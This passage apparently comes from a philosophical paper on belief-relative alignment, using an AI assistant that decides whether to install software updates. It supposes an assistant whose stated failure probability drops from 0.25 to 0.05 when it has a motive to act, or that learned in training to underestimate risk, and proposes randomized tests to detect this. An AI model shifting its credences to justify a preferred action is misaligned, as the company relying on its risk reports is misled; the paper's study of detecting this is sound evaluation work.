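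Withholding judgment on whether the assistant is aligned does not mean concluding that it is. A company could reasonably refuse to let it install updates unsupervised because nobody can tell whether it acts in the company's interest.

### A failure of alignment or of competence

There is a good case for treating incoherence as a failure of competence rather than alignment. Nobody is fully coherent, and an employee who misjudges how two probabilities fit together may be as loyal as any other. Belief-relative alignment already excuses credences that are badly wrong about the world, so it would be odd not to excuse small errors in arithmetic. The remedy is also the usual one for incompetence, which is more reasoning or better training.

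The opposing case is that when a system's credences support conflicting actions, no action counts as best for its principal by those credences. An inaccurate assistant can be trying to serve the company with the information it has, but an incoherent one may postpone an update in one session and install it in the next on the same evidence, and the company bears the consequences of both. The incoherent assistant could also have found its inconsistency by reflection alone, whereas the inaccurate one would have needed new information to discover that what it had was false.

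Incoherence seems closer to incompetence than to misalignment, because it need not favour anyone's interests over the principal's. But neglecting to check for it can be a failure of alignment, since checking is itself an act with benefits and drawbacks. Elga and Rayo apply expected utility to the choice of what to think about next. Suppose the assistant expects that comparing its estimates would lose the company 1 unit of value and have a 30% chance of revealing an error worth 10 units. The expected benefit of checking is 3 units, which outweighs the loss, so an assistant that skips the check is not doing what is best by its own credences. The same assistant would be blameless if finding the error required a week of calculation.

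### Credences that shift to suit an act

Incoherence is more troubling when it serves an aim. For example, an assistant might put the chance of failure at 0.25 when someone merely asks, but at 0.05 whenever it has a reason to install the update. If it sincerely believes the lower figure when it acts, then installing is the better choice by its active credence. That decision would count as aligned in the belief-relative sense, as would any other for which the assistant could persuade itself of a suitable belief.

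Small models' stated probabilities move when payoffs appear, but this alone does not show that they move to justify an act. Yamin and colleagues measured the size of the movement, not its direction, so a model whose probabilities moved at random in response to payoffs would get the same score as one that adjusted them to justify its choices.

A low probability of failure when a model installs an update does not show whether a motive lowered the estimate, because an honest model with noisy credences also goes ahead more often when its estimate happens to be low. The tester should assign the motive at random. In half of the sessions, the tester could tell the model that its performance rating depends on how many updates it installs, and in the other half that it depends on how many it postpones, while keeping the evidence about the update the same. Noise would affect both groups equally, so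 if the average probability of failure were 0.08 in the first group and 0.22 in the second, the difference in motive would have moved it by 14 percentage points.

An assistant that fails this test has an alignment problem even if it is sincere, because something other than the principal's interest is shaping its beliefs. The natural correction is to judge its acts by the credence it has when it gains nothing from either choice. In this example, that credence is 0.25, so installing the update was wrong. The comparison is fair only if the motive carries no information about the risk. A user may be eager to install an update because they have tested it, and a lower estimate of the risk would then be reasonable.

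The correction also assumes that a neutral setting exists. A model rewarded in training for finishing tasks might have learned to underestimate the risk of going ahead, and it might do so in every setting, including when someone merely asks about the risk. Its credences could then be stable, coherent and consistent with all its actions, so comparing its answers with each other would not reveal the bias. An evaluator could find it only by comparing the credences with the evidence or with how often updates fail.
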